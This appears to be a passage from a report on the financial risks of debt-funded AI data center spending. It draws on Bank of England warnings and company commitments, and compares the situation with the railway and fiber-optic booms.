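A poor return does more damage when a company has borrowed to invest. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies' AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. The Bank calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others.

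Wells describes a $29 billion expansion of a Meta data center, financed with $26 billion of debt and $3 billion from shareholders. At a hypothetical interest rate of 6%, the debt would cost $1.56 billion a year. If the data center earned 8% a year on its full cost, it would bring in $2.32 billion, leaving shareholders $760 million, a return of about 25%. If it earned 5%, it would bring in $1.45 billion and shareholders would lose $110 million a year, although the same data center would have made a profit without debt.

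Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that six large cloud companies have a potential exposure of just over $4 trillion when the Bank includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment. The companies will receive computing power and other assets in return, so this figure is not a forecast of losses.

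These spending commitments make it harder for firms to stop investing in AI. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending beyond 2031. That is more than two years of revenue at its current pace. If demand for AI fell, Alphabet could cancel future plans but would still owe much of this money.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have large profits from other businesses, so they could survive losses that would bankrupt a smaller borrower. The danger is greater for Oracle, which has less cash coming in, and for data center companies that depend on one or two customers.

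### Railways and fiber-optic cable

Investors have lost heavily before on technology that turned out to be useful. In the 1840s British investors put enormous sums into new railways. The network roughly tripled in length between 1844 and 1850, but railway shares fell by about two-thirds from their 1845 peak. Too many companies had built lines that competed with one another or served places with few passengers, though many of those lines still carry trains.

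American telecom companies repeated the pattern in the late 1990s. They borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, and executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Most of the new cable lay unused, prices collapsed, and many of the companies went bankrupt.

One of them, Global Crossing, had debts of about $12 billion when it failed in January 2002. ST Telemedia, a Singapore company, bought about 60% of it for $250 million and kept the network running, while the original shareholders lost everything. Level 3, another telecom company, bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion, including debt. The cables had been useful throughout, but the first owners had paid too much for them.

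Both booms also support a common defense of AI spending, which is that firms have to spend before they see returns. A railway, for example, earns nothing until it has track. Wells reports an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve theory, that firms make $9 or $10 of hidden investment, such as learning and reorganization, for each dollar they spend on new technology. If that is right, weak early returns are normal. But investors in unprofitable railways could have made the same argument, so it can't show whether any particular company will recover its money.

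AI data centers differ from the cables of the 1990s in two ways. Customers are using the new capacity almost as fast as Amazon can install it, according to Jassy, whereas most of the fiber lay idle. That makes a sudden collapse less likely as long as customers can keep paying. However, AI chips may be out of date within a few years, while a cable can carry more data each time its owner improves the equipment at either end. Someone who buys a failed data center in 2032 may get a valuable building and power supply, but the chips could be worth very little.

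Overbuilding can also help firms that buy AI. After the telecom crash, internet companies could send data cheaply over cables that others had paid for. If cloud companies build too many data centers, they will probably have to cut prices to fill them. The consultancy could then pay less for the same AI tools, while the data centers' owners lose money.
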